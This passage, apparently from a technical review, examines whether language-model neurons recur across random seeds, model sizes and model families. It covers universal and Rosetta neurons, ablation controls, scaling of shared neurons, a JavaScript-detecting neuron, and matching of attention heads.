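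The count also depends on which model the comparison starts from. In the table's columns, B2's best match is A1 at 0.82, while the best matches for B1 and B3 reach only 0.25 and 0.20. If the baselines are again about 0.2, two of A's three neurons are universal but only one of B's. Some papers, such as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), count only pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match, which would leave only A1 and B2 in this table. A universal neuron in the sense used here has a close counterpart in the other models, but may share it with other neurons.

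### The count in GPT-2 and Pythia

The main experiment used five copies of GPT-2 medium and 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. The researchers computed the correlations from running totals because storing one model's activations on that much text would take about 39 terabytes. In the reference copy, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%, though the paper reports 1.23%) had an excess correlation above 0.5.

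The share of universal neurons was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues found the 4.16% figure surprising and suggested that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small. The two models also differ in training text, in how they encode word order, and in the use of dropout (randomly zeroing some values during training), any of which might matter.

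Neurons that recurred did so consistently. For each universal neuron, the researchers found its highest correlation with any neuron in each copy of the model, then compared the copies with the closest and weakest matches. These correlations differed by 0.105 on average. If one other seed reproduces a function in a single neuron, the rest therefore probably do too.

Best matches also tended to be at similar depths, even though the search allowed any layer. This would considerably shorten the search for a known neuron's counterpart in a retrained model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only neighbouring layers in larger models, where comparing every pair of neurons would take too much compute.

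The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, as the researchers acknowledge, and neurons just above and below it differ little. Still, the universal neurons looked unusual in other ways. They typically had large weights and strongly negative biases, so they were inactive on most text but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The activations of other neurons, measured before the function $\sigma$, usually had a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

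### Which universal neurons resemble skills

To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label $y$, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

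where $\beta$ is the share of tokens labelled "yes". Suppose a neuron's activation has a variance of 1 over all text, 0.2 on tokens without a digit and 1.5 on the 10% of tokens with one. The score is 1 − (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5) = 0.67, so the label accounts for two thirds of the variation.

The most common families are below, with the first layer numbered 0.

| Family | What the neuron responds to | Usual depth | Resemblance to a skill |
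|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word | First two layers | None |
| Position | Where the token stands in the text, whatever the token is | Layers 0–2 | None |
| Previous token | What the preceding token was, such as a comma | Mostly layers 4–6 | None |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular depth | Some: grammar |
| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as places in Japan, medical text or text not in English | Not stated | Some: a language or subject area |

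Unigram neurons were the most common type. Some respond to single letters, and the researchers found these for 18 of the 26 letters. Unigram neurons probably contribute to almost everything the model does with the words they respond to, so switching them off would not remove just one skill.

Syntax and semantic neurons are closer to what a developer would look for. A neuron active on plurals could help a model choose between "is" and "are", and one active on all non-English text could matter for translation. But these labels describe only when the neurons are active. Testing whether the model needs its medical neurons to answer medical questions would require ablation.

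No family in the list corresponds to arithmetic, sentiment or logical reasoning, but this is only weak evidence that such neurons don't recur. The automated tests relied mainly on properties of words and on grammatical labels, so they were more likely to find neurons for words and grammar. Gurnee and colleagues expect they missed many semantic neurons because topics are harder to label automatically. Models with a few hundred million parameters also have few skills that anyone would want to remove.

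Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of each possible next token. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers had a recognisable effect. Some raised the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Others lowered the scores of such a set, or split the whole vocabulary into tokens that became more likely and tokens that became less likely.

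Counting all neurons, universal or not, the five copies of GPT-2 medium had similar proportions of each type at each depth. In each copy, neurons that promote a set of tokens became more common from about the halfway point, but neurons that suppress a set outnumbered them close to the end. The copies shared this pattern even though only about 1% of neurons in the reference copy had close counterparts in the others. A researcher could therefore predict what kinds of neuron a new copy will contain and roughly where, but could not use the pattern to identify a particular neuron.

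A few neurons had more general functions. Neuron 945 in the last layer of the reference copy mainly affected how confident the model was, and left the ranking of the next tokens mostly unchanged. Another neuron, in layer 4, influenced whether a particular attention head in the next layer was effectively on or off. These neurons, too, are involved in processes that many tasks are likely to share.

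### A second count, and how it changes during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, 2025) repeated the count on five copies of GPT-2 small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the full run). They used 5 million tokens and tried three thresholds.

| Training steps | Universal at threshold 0.4 | Universal at threshold 0.5 | Universal at threshold 0.6 |
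|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five, so any single percentage should be read together with its threshold.

At a threshold of 0.5, Nandan and colleagues' share of 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The most likely reason is that the two studies applied the threshold differently. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over the four comparison models and then applied the threshold. Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each comparison model separately, which gave four sets of universal neurons, and averaged the four percentages.

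A neuron with excess correlations of 0.62, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.30 in the four comparisons averages 0.48, so it is not universal under the averaging rule. Under the pairwise rule, it is universal in two of the four comparisons and counts as half a neuron. Conversely, a neuron with one very high value and three slightly below 0.5 can be universal under the averaging rule but count as only a quarter of a neuron under the pairwise rule. The first case should be more common, because the number of neurons in the table falls steeply as the threshold rises. More neurons lie just below 0.5 than just above it, so variation between comparisons moves more of them above 0.5 than below it.

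The smaller text sample may also have contributed. A neuron active on one token in a million is active about 100 times in the larger sample and 5 times in the smaller one, so its best match in the smaller sample is less reliable. The difference in training stage probably had the opposite effect, since the share was still rising slightly at 300,000 steps.

Nandan and colleagues also measured persistence, the probability that a neuron that is universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one. Persistence was over 80% overall, above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. With 4.74% of neurons universal at the first checkpoint and 5.56% at the second, 80% persistence would mean that about a third of the universal neurons at 200,000 steps were new. Some of these changes must be neurons that moved slightly across the threshold. Most of the rise in the share of universal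 neurons happened in the first quarter of training, so whatever makes these neurons recur seems to take effect early.

### The ablation comparison

Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over token positions $T$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{x} P_t(x) \log \frac{P_t(x)}{Q_t(x)}$$

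$P_t(x)$ is the probability the intact model gives to token $x$ at position $t$, and $Q_t(x)$ is the probability after ablation. If the two agree everywhere, the result is zero. Ablating the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the model's error. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. This fits the many unigram neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in the first two layers, because a model that loses information about individual words early will do worse at nearly everything.

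Ablating "all non-universal neurons" as a control reportedly changed very little. The two groups were not matched in size. In a typical comparison, 5.71% of neurons are universal, which is about 2,100 neurons, compared with nearly 34,800 others.

The larger control group did less damage than the smaller group, which would make the result more remarkable if it held, since ablating more neurons normally does more damage. But the result is hard to believe, because it would mean that GPT-2 small can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons with minimal change to its predictions. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B gave almost no exact answers when Kabakibo and colleagues ran it on a random 70% of its neurons. The paper on GPT-2 doesn't explain the result, but the control may have ablated fewer neurons than the description implies. The comparison should carry little weight until someone repeats it.

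*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used a better control. It ablated the neurons selected for each of 16 constructs and subtracted the average damage caused by ablating 20 random sets of the same size. It used the average because a few random sets happened to include neurons that the whole model depends on, which made the spread of the random results unstable. In a stricter test against 320 random sets, ablating the selected neurons did more damage than ablating any random set for 2 of the 16 constructs early in training and for 8 at the end.

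Even ablating equal numbers of universal and random neurons would not be quite a fair comparison, because universal neurons tend to have large weights, and ablating a neuron with large weights generally does more damage, whether or not it recurs. A fair control would draw random neurons from the same layers and with similar weights. The experiment would also have to measure performance on particular tasks, since a change in predictions on general text can't distinguish a skill neuron from one that every task depends on.

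### Are skill neurons universal?

The evidence on universal neurons and skill neurons comes from separate experiments. No published study seems to have selected skill neurons in several seeds and then checked whether they match, though three studies come fairly close.

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) is the nearest precedent. It ranks neurons in translation models by how strongly they correlate with neurons in other models, which may come from different random seeds. The researchers expected similar important neurons to emerge in different models, so they used this correlation to measure importance. The question here is instead how many of the neurons that matter for one skill recur.

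*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used five random seeds to search for the neurons that protein models use to detect repeated sequences. In ESM-3, the five resulting circuits contained 9,461 distinct neurons, of which 3,394 appeared in at least four circuits. The seeds varied the search within one trained model, so this is another measure of how much the lists of neurons vary without retraining.

*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports retraining only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed pretrained model. Neurons identified with one adapter could still switch the model between memorising and generalising with a newly trained adapter in 54.8% to 77.1% of cases. Both versions used the same pretrained model, which contained most of these neurons, so the neurons kept the same index numbers.

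*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* found that skill neurons tend to be more task-specific in higher layers. The largest family of universal neurons is in the first two layers and responds to single words, which suggests little overlap between skill neurons and universal neurons. But universal neurons have large weights, so any search for important neurons may be more likely to find them.

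The experiment that would settle it is not complicated, and suitable models exist. The copies of GPT-2 are public, as are the PolyPythias, a set of Pythia models trained from several seeds. It would have four steps:

1. Select the top 1,000 neurons for a skill in each copy of GPT-2 medium, with the same scoring method and several separate sets of examples.
2. Match all neurons across the copies by activation, without using the lists.
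3. Count the skill neurons that are universal, and count how many of their partners are on the other copy's list.
4. Ablate the partners in the other copy, and compare the loss of the skill with the loss from that copy's own list and from matched random sets.

If skill neurons are as likely to be universal as any other neurons, about 13 of the 1,000 (1.3%) should be universal. The standard deviation is about 3.5, so any count from 6 to 20 would be consistent with chance. A sharper test is whether the partners of these universal neurons are on the other copy's list of skill neurons. A list of 1,000 covers about 1% of the model, so the number expected by chance is only 0.13 of the 13 partners. Even three or four would be strong evidence that skill neurons recur as skill neurons.

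The figure of 13 holds only if universal neurons are spread evenly, which they may not be. If all 1,000 skill neurons were in layers where 3% of neurons are universal, the number expected by chance would be 30. The expected number should therefore be calculated separately for each layer and for neurons with weights of similar size. Otherwise, an excess could mean only that both searches tend to pick out neurons with large weights in the same part of the model.

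The choice of text for step 2 matters too. Arithmetic makes up little of the Pile, so two neurons that behave identically on sums could have a low correlation because they differ on other text. If the comparison used only task prompts, such as film reviews, any two neurons that separate positive from negative sentences would correlate, even if they had nothing else in common. Running the comparison on both kinds of text would show how much the result depends on the choice.

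If the count came to 130, ten times the chance level, that would be a clear scientific result, but 870 of the 1,000 skill neurons would still have no close counterpart. Whether a developer could use the 130 depends on step 4, since ablating a small set of neurons can badly damage one skill and leave another intact.

### When several neurons share one function

All these counts could understate how much two models have in common, because they only include matches between individual neurons. A function that sits in one neuron in the first model may be divided among several in the second.

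Suppose a neuron in model A is active on all numerals, which make up 4% of tokens, and is otherwise off. Model B has four neurons that each respond to a different quarter of the numerals. If every activation is either 0 or 1, the correlation between A's neuron and any one of B's is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.96}{0.04 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.49$$

Even before subtracting the baseline, this is below 0.5, so A's neuron is not universal. Yet adding up B's four neurons reproduces it exactly.

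Something like this probably happens often. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement, and two training runs need not divide such a function in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on vision models, in which separately trained networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. In their preprint, they took the low number of neurons that recur across seeds as a further sign that single neurons are the wrong level at which to study most of what a network does. The published version omits that remark, and the number does not strictly establish it, because a low correlation could mean either that the function is divided among neurons or that the other model lacks it.

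One way to tell these apart is to predict the activation of A's neuron from a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer of B and check the prediction on new text. If the prediction fails, B's layer probably doesn't contain the information in a simple form. If it succeeds, the information is there, but that is a much weaker finding than a matched neuron, because a weighted sum of 4,096 neurons can pick up information that model B never uses. Rotating the layer would also not change the result, since any weighted sum of the neurons can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the rotated elements. The rotated baseline used to interpret excess correlation would therefore be useless here. Allowing only a handful of neurons in the sum would be a reasonable compromise, because a small group of real neurons can then predict better than an equally small group of random blends.

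If four neurons in model B together perform the function of one in model A, and do little else, a developer can switch off all four to remove the skill. But if the function exists in B only as a weighted sum over thousands of neurons, there is no small set to switch off, even though both models represent the same thing.

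## Neurons across model sizes and between families

When small models differ only in random seed, 1–5% of one model's neurons have a close counterpart in the others. The largest study of recurring neurons between model families uses a definition of a match from research on image models.

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced the term "Rosetta neurons" in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) for neurons that match across different models. They compared eight vision models, five that analyse images and three that generate them. Each neuron's activations across an image form a map of where it responds. The researchers correlated these maps over 1,600 generated images and kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five best matches. After they merged near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained, including heads, hands and outlines. The researchers also used the matches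 to edit images. In one example, they searched for a generator input that reproduced the matched activations from a picture of a dog, and the generator produced a cat in the same pose.

### Matching neurons in different language models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues applied a stricter rule to language models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026). Neuron $u$ in model A and neuron $v$ in model B are Rosetta neurons if each is the other's single best match by activation correlation $\rho$, whatever their layers:

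$$v = \arg\max_{v'} \rho(u, v') \quad \text{and} \quad u = \arg\max_{u'} \rho(u', v)$$

Unlike the definition of universal neurons, this rule sets no minimum correlation. A pair with a correlation of 0.3 counts if neither neuron has a better match.

To compare families, the researchers also had to align tokens, because tokenizers (the rules for splitting text into tokens) can differ. They split the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary. If one tokenizer splits "strawberry jam" into "straw", "berry" and " jam", and the other into "strawberry" and " jam", then "strawberry" becomes one span. The first model's activations on "straw" and "berry" are averaged, so activations of 0 and 4 become 2. Averaging weakens the measured response of neurons that respond to only one piece of a word, so it may hide some matches between families.

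The number of mutual best matches expected by chance has to be measured, because real correlations between two models' neurons are far from independent. One neuron can be the best match for a great many others. In two models with $N$ neurons each, a pair is a mutual best match if its correlation is the highest of the $2N-1$ in its row and column. If the correlations were independent random numbers, each pair would be a mutual best match with probability $1/(2N-1)$, and the $N^2$ pairs would produce about $N/2$ matches, or half of all neurons.

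The researchers found 3,156 matches between two trained copies of Pythia-160M. Between untrained copies of Pythia, they found only 51 to 143, with no steady increase from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They also shuffled the text positions of one model in a trained pair, so that its activations no longer lined up with the other's, and found roughly 20 to 100 matches. Nearly all of the matches between the trained copies must therefore depend on shared responses to the text.

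These 3,156 neurons are not necessarily all close matches. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter test and counted 1.26% of Pythia-160M's 36,864 neurons, about 460, as universal. Most of the 3,156 would probably fail that test.

A comparison of Pythia-160M with GPT-2 small gave 2,672 Rosetta neurons, 85% as many as a comparison of two Pythia seeds. Changing the family therefore seems to lose few matches beyond those lost by changing the seed, which is surprising given how much else differs between the families. The counts do not show whether the same Pythia neurons match in both comparisons.

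A neuron's depth may be less useful for finding its match in another model family than in a model trained from another seed. In one set of three matched neurons, those in Pythia-160M and OPT-125M are in the first layer, but the one in GPT-2 small is in the tenth of twelve layers. Rosetta neurons in Pythia were also spread over many depths, and no single distribution across layers was common to all model sizes.

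### How the number of shared neurons grows

For the main experiment, Dravid and colleagues used about 10 million tokens from the Pile and models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They compared models of similar size, from Pythia-160M and OPT-125M up to OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. Some comparisons covered three families and kept only neurons with a match in both of the others. In each series, the number of Rosetta neurons $R$ grew roughly as a power of the number of neurons $N$:

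$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{R}{N} = c\,N^{\alpha - 1}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Since it is positive but below 1, larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total.

The models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of shared neurons grows by a factor of $50^{0.6} \approx 10.5$, so their share of all neurons in the largest model is 10.5/50, or about a fifth, of their share in the smallest.

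| Exponent | Growth in shared neurons when $N$ grows 50-fold | New share, relative to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 31% |

In Pythia-160M, 7.2% of neurons had a match in GPT-2 small. If the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6, the share would fall to about 1.5% in a model with 2 million neurons, which is still about 30,000 neurons.

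The power laws fit the counts very well ($R^2$ of about 0.99), but some series are short. The one for Pythia and GPT-2 has only three points, which many curves would fit, and the one for Pythia and OPT has six. A separate experiment with two seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes is more convincing, because all the models had the same training recipe and processed the same amount of text.

| Pythia size | Neurons | Rosetta neurons between two seeds | Share |
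|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

These counts give an exponent of 0.68. By the Rosetta definition, the share of universal neurons falls as models grow, at least up to 410 million parameters. Gurnee and colleagues had suspected this, partly because earlier research found fewer neurons with good verbal explanations in larger models, but they said that settling the question would require larger models trained from several seeds.

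Less-trained models can have more matches than better-trained ones. After 1,000 training steps, the two 410M models had 9,770 Rosetta neurons, almost twice the final number. The count then dropped to 3,787 at 10,000 steps and stayed near 5,150 from 25,000 steps onward.

Inactive neurons could explain part of the falling share in OPT. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found "dead" neurons, whose activation was exactly zero on every one of more than 20 million tokens. Larger models had more of them, and in some layers of the largest model they made up over 70% of neurons. A neuron that is always zero has no correlation with any other, so it cannot match. Dead neurons are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the share also fell in Pythia, which uses an activation function that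 rarely gives exact zeros.

All the vision models in the 2026 study except DINOv3 had similar exponents. DINOv3, whose training adds constraints on its intermediate activations, showed no clear trend. The growth law may therefore depend on training method as well as model size.

### A model of limited capacity

To explain why shared neurons grow more slowly than the total, Dravid and colleagues model a network that has more features to represent than neurons. A feature here is any property of the text worth detecting, from a common word to a programming language. The model ranks features by importance, meaning how much a clean signal for the feature would improve the network's predictions. Importance falls as a power of the rank $r$:

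$$w_r = C\,r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

With $\beta = 2$, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which is the variance due to that feature divided by the variance from everything else, measured in the neuron most devoted to the feature. A score of 3 means the feature accounts for three quarters of that neuron's variance. A score of 0 means no single neuron carries a clear signal for the feature, although many neurons together may still represent it.

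Isolation has diminishing returns. If a noisy neuron is the only evidence about a normally distributed feature, it reduces the uncertain part of the feature's variance to $1/(1+s_r)$, and the resulting improvement in prediction is proportional to $\log(1+s_r)$. The supply of isolation is also limited, because the total variance of the activations grows only in proportion to $N$. The best allocation therefore maximises

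$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, since otherwise moving some from one feature to another would help. The value of a little extra is the derivative of $w_r \log(1+s_r)$, so for some constant $\lambda$,

$$\frac{C\,r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r} = \lambda$$

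Isolation falls with rank until it reaches zero at a cutoff rank $r_0$. Setting $s_r = 0$ there gives $\lambda = C\,r_0^{-\beta}$, and therefore

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r \le r_0$$

with no isolation beyond $r_0$. The budget determines where the cutoff lies. Treating rank as continuous and integrating $s_r$ from rank 1 to the cutoff gives

$$\frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1 = \kappa N$$

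For large networks the term $r_0^{\beta}$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Finally, suppose that a neuron finds its counterpart in another model only if its feature's isolation is at least some threshold $\tau$. The last rank that qualifies is

$$r_\tau = r_0\,(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$$

This is a fixed fraction of $r_0$, so the number of Rosetta neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

With $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the budget equation reduces to $N = (r_0 - 1)^2$. A network of 9,801 neurons has its cutoff at rank 100, and with $\tau = 3$ the first 50 features have Rosetta neurons. A network with four times as many neurons has its cutoff at rank 199 and about twice as many Rosetta neurons, or about 100. Two neurons that isolate the same feature equally well, with unrelated interference, have a correlation of $s/(1+s)$, so the threshold of 3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.75.

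The assumed decline in importance largely determines the result, since the exponent is $1/\beta$. The observed exponents require $\beta$ to be between about 1.4 and 2. The researchers did not measure $\beta$ separately, so the model can fit those exponents but does not predict them.

The exponent also depends on the assumed forms of the budget and the returns. If the budget grew as $N^{\gamma}$, the exponent would be $\gamma/\beta$. If the returns followed $s_r^{a}$ instead of a logarithm, with $a$ between 0 and 1, it would be $(1-a)/\beta$. The step from isolation to matching assumes that separately trained models rank features alike but mix the less important ones differently. In simulations, the matching procedure closely recovered the expected exponents, but this tested only the matching step because the simulated activations were given the isolation scores that the model predicts.

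The solution is also implausible as a literal description of real neurons. With $\beta = 2$, the most important feature gets about 60% of the budget in any large network, so one neuron would have to carry most of the network's activation variance. The model is still a reasonable explanation of why growth could be slower than linear.

### More selective and more specialised neurons

The capacity model also implies that the features with their own neurons become better isolated as networks grow, while the other neurons remain mixtures. Dravid and colleagues call this separation the neuron polarization effect. They looked for it by comparing each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and calculating the excess kurtosis of the similarities. Excess kurtosis is about zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are extreme, as when a neuron strongly affects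 only a few tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size among Rosetta neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, and stayed near zero among the other neurons.

Part of this could be a selection effect. Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of larger models, and a neuron that responds sharply to one thing is probably easier to match than one that responds to several. The Rosetta neurons in larger models could therefore be more selective on average even if neurons in general did not become more selective with model size.

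The text that activates Rosetta neurons is more informative about skills. The researchers took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and sorted them by type of document. They divided each type's share of these passages by its share of all the text. Code made up 12% of the tokens, so if it supplied 24% of the top passages, it would score 2. Code and mathematics were more overrepresented in larger Pythia models, while general prose and conversation declined. Qwen2.5 also shifted towards code and mathematics as model size increased, but random samples of other neurons did not shift consistently. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so their shift did not come from larger models seeing more code.

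The evidence for mathematics is narrow because all the passages in that category came from one dataset, DM Mathematics. A neuron that responds to that dataset's format would therefore count as mathematical.

### The JavaScript neuron

Recurring neurons can be specialised. For example, neuron 11,168 in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript and has a partner in OPT-6.7B. The researchers chose it using only the Pile. They used a language model to describe what each neuron's top passages had in common, then took the Rosetta neuron with the strongest average activation among those labelled as JavaScript-related. They chose a comparison neuron by the same rule from the non-Rosetta neurons in that layer.

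They then tested both on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript makes up about 6% of it, or 16 million tokens. For each neuron, they ranked the functions by average activation and kept the highest-ranked 16 million tokens. The F1 score combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. A perfect score is 1.

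The researchers tested whether the selected code was useful by training the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each selection and measuring its perplexity on new JavaScript. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Selection method | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
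| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

A single neuron was therefore almost as good as the true labels. It also matched the F1 score from asking Pythia-6.9B to name each function's language, and took half the time because the computation could stop at layer 16. However, most of the fall in perplexity came from training on any code at all, as random functions reduced it from 6.73 to 3.59.

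The gap in F1 between the two neurons is less informative than it looks, because the comparison involves only one neuron of each kind and the non-Rosetta neuron responds to web code more broadly, including PHP. A non-Rosetta neuron from another layer might have done better. The researchers also filtered code with only the Pythia neuron, so they did not directly test whether its partner in OPT-6.7B detects JavaScript equally well.

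Still, the match and the filtering result together are good evidence that some specialised neurons recur between families. A developer who knew of such a neuron in one model could find a candidate in another by matching activations, without searching again for neurons tied to the skill. Matching takes about 30 minutes on eight GPUs for models of around 100 million parameters and about 24 hours for those of around 30 billion.

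Dravid and colleagues did not ablate the JavaScript neuron, so they did not test whether disabling it would remove the skill. They only ablated, as a group, all 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had matches in GPT-2 small. Perplexity on the Pile rose far more than when they ablated random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. These random sets are a better control than the one Nandan and colleagues used for universal neurons, but the test still measures general damage. Rosetta neurons as a group seem to matter for prediction as a whole, so the full list is a poor choice for removing one skill.

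### From a small model to a larger one

The study compares models of similar size, so it does not match neurons in small models with neurons in large ones. Some of the larger models' code neurons could be counterparts of the smaller models' code neurons, or all of them could be different.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, came closer by following the same features through seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They labelled text for more than 100 features, such as its language, parts of speech and the occupations of people it mentions. For each feature, they trained simple classifiers and lowered the maximum number of neurons each could use from 256 to 1. If a classifier with one neuron does well, the feature has something close to its own neuron.

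Only sufficiently large models had good single neurons for facts about people and for some types of context, such as particular programming languages. Results for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size. Other features seemed to split as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The researchers think this probably explains why some features became less concentrated, and suggest testing it by predicting the small model's neuron from a few of the larger model's neurons. If they are right, searching the larger model for the single best counterpart to a small model's neuron would miss most of that neuron's function.

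They also ablated individual neurons that respond to French. Ablating one raised the loss (prediction error) on French text by 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The effect shrank about 40-fold while the number of neurons grew 43-fold, from about 12,000 to 524,000. These results suggest that a single neuron matters much less in a large model even when it responds to the same thing, though two models are too few to establish a general rule. The JavaScript neuron is in a model of the same size and family as the larger one, so ablating it alone might have little effect on JavaScript.

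*Repetition Neurons* (2024) found a similar decline for the neurons involved when a model gets stuck repeating itself. It selected the top 0.5% of neurons separately in Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B. These were mainly in the last layer in Gemma-7B, but not in Gemma-2B. Deactivating them did less to prevent repetition in the larger model, although activating them still had a large effect, so a behaviour does not always depend on the neurons that can produce it.

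Some kinds of neuron become less distinct as models grow. In OPT-125M, Voita and colleagues found ten neurons in the second layer that together covered every position in the text, each active only in certain ranges of positions. Larger models encoded position less explicitly, while neurons that respond only to a particular word and its variants became more common, reaching 5,351 in the 66B model. A list of neuron types from a small model may therefore not hold for a larger one, even in the same family.

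### Following directions instead of neurons

Other researchers have compared model sizes using directions in the residual stream (weighted combinations of its coordinates), which doesn't require matching individual neurons. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-12B's activations for exam questions and kept the features with reliable labels, such as "Economic Growth Factors". They rotated the activations of nine smaller Pythia models to fit those of the 12B model as closely as possible. Fewer than 5% of the labelled features were active in models below 200 million parameters, compared with about 95% at 410 million.

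This sudden jump is hard to reconcile with the varied patterns in single neurons. One possible reason is that the autoencoder allows only one active feature per question. If a small model's rotated activations all pointed in roughly the same direction, the same few features would be active for every question, even if the model distinguished between subjects.

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) matched autoencoder features between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and found that the sets of matched features agreed most closely in the middle layers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model scored 0.73, while random pairings scored at most 0.034. The researchers suggest that interpretability tools built on the 2B model could work unchanged on the 9B model, but they did not test this. A high score for a whole layer also does not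 guarantee a good match for any particular feature.

A more demanding test is to pass activations from one model into another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a map between the residual streams of two models:

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b$$

They ran text through the early layers of GPT-2 small, applied the map and finished the computation in the later layers of GPT-2 medium. The loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium. Almost all the information the small model uses for prediction therefore survived the transfer. The same procedure worked less well from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, where the combined model had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two originals.

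With such a map, a researcher can translate a known direction in the small model into one in the large model. The result is a direction in the residual stream, not a set of neurons to ablate. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium's has 1,024, so the mapped directions can span at most 768 of the larger model's dimensions. If a skill first appears in the larger model, the smaller model has no direction for it, and researchers have to search the larger model directly.

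## Attention heads and circuits across seeds and sizes

Attention heads are easier than neurons to compare between models. There are far fewer of them (Pythia-160M has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons), and some have functions that a short test can detect in any model. Researchers can therefore search for heads by function instead of matching units one by one. They have found the same kinds of head in many models, but often in different places.

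### Recognising a head by its function

In "Maria Lopez opened the meeting, and everyone thanked Maria", an induction head attends from the second "Maria" to "Lopez", the word after the first "Maria", and raises the probability that "Lopez" comes next. A name-mover head copies a name from earlier in the sentence. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it attends from the last word to "Mary" and makes "Mary" a likely next word.

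In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) scored heads for induction and name-moving using tests that don't depend on a head's layer or number. For induction, they repeated a stretch of text and measured how much attention each token in the second copy gave to the token that had followed it in the first. For name-moving, they took the vector $x$ for a name, computed what the head would write if it attended only to that name, $W_O W_V x$, and converted the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A head's copy score is the share of names that rank among the top five tokens.

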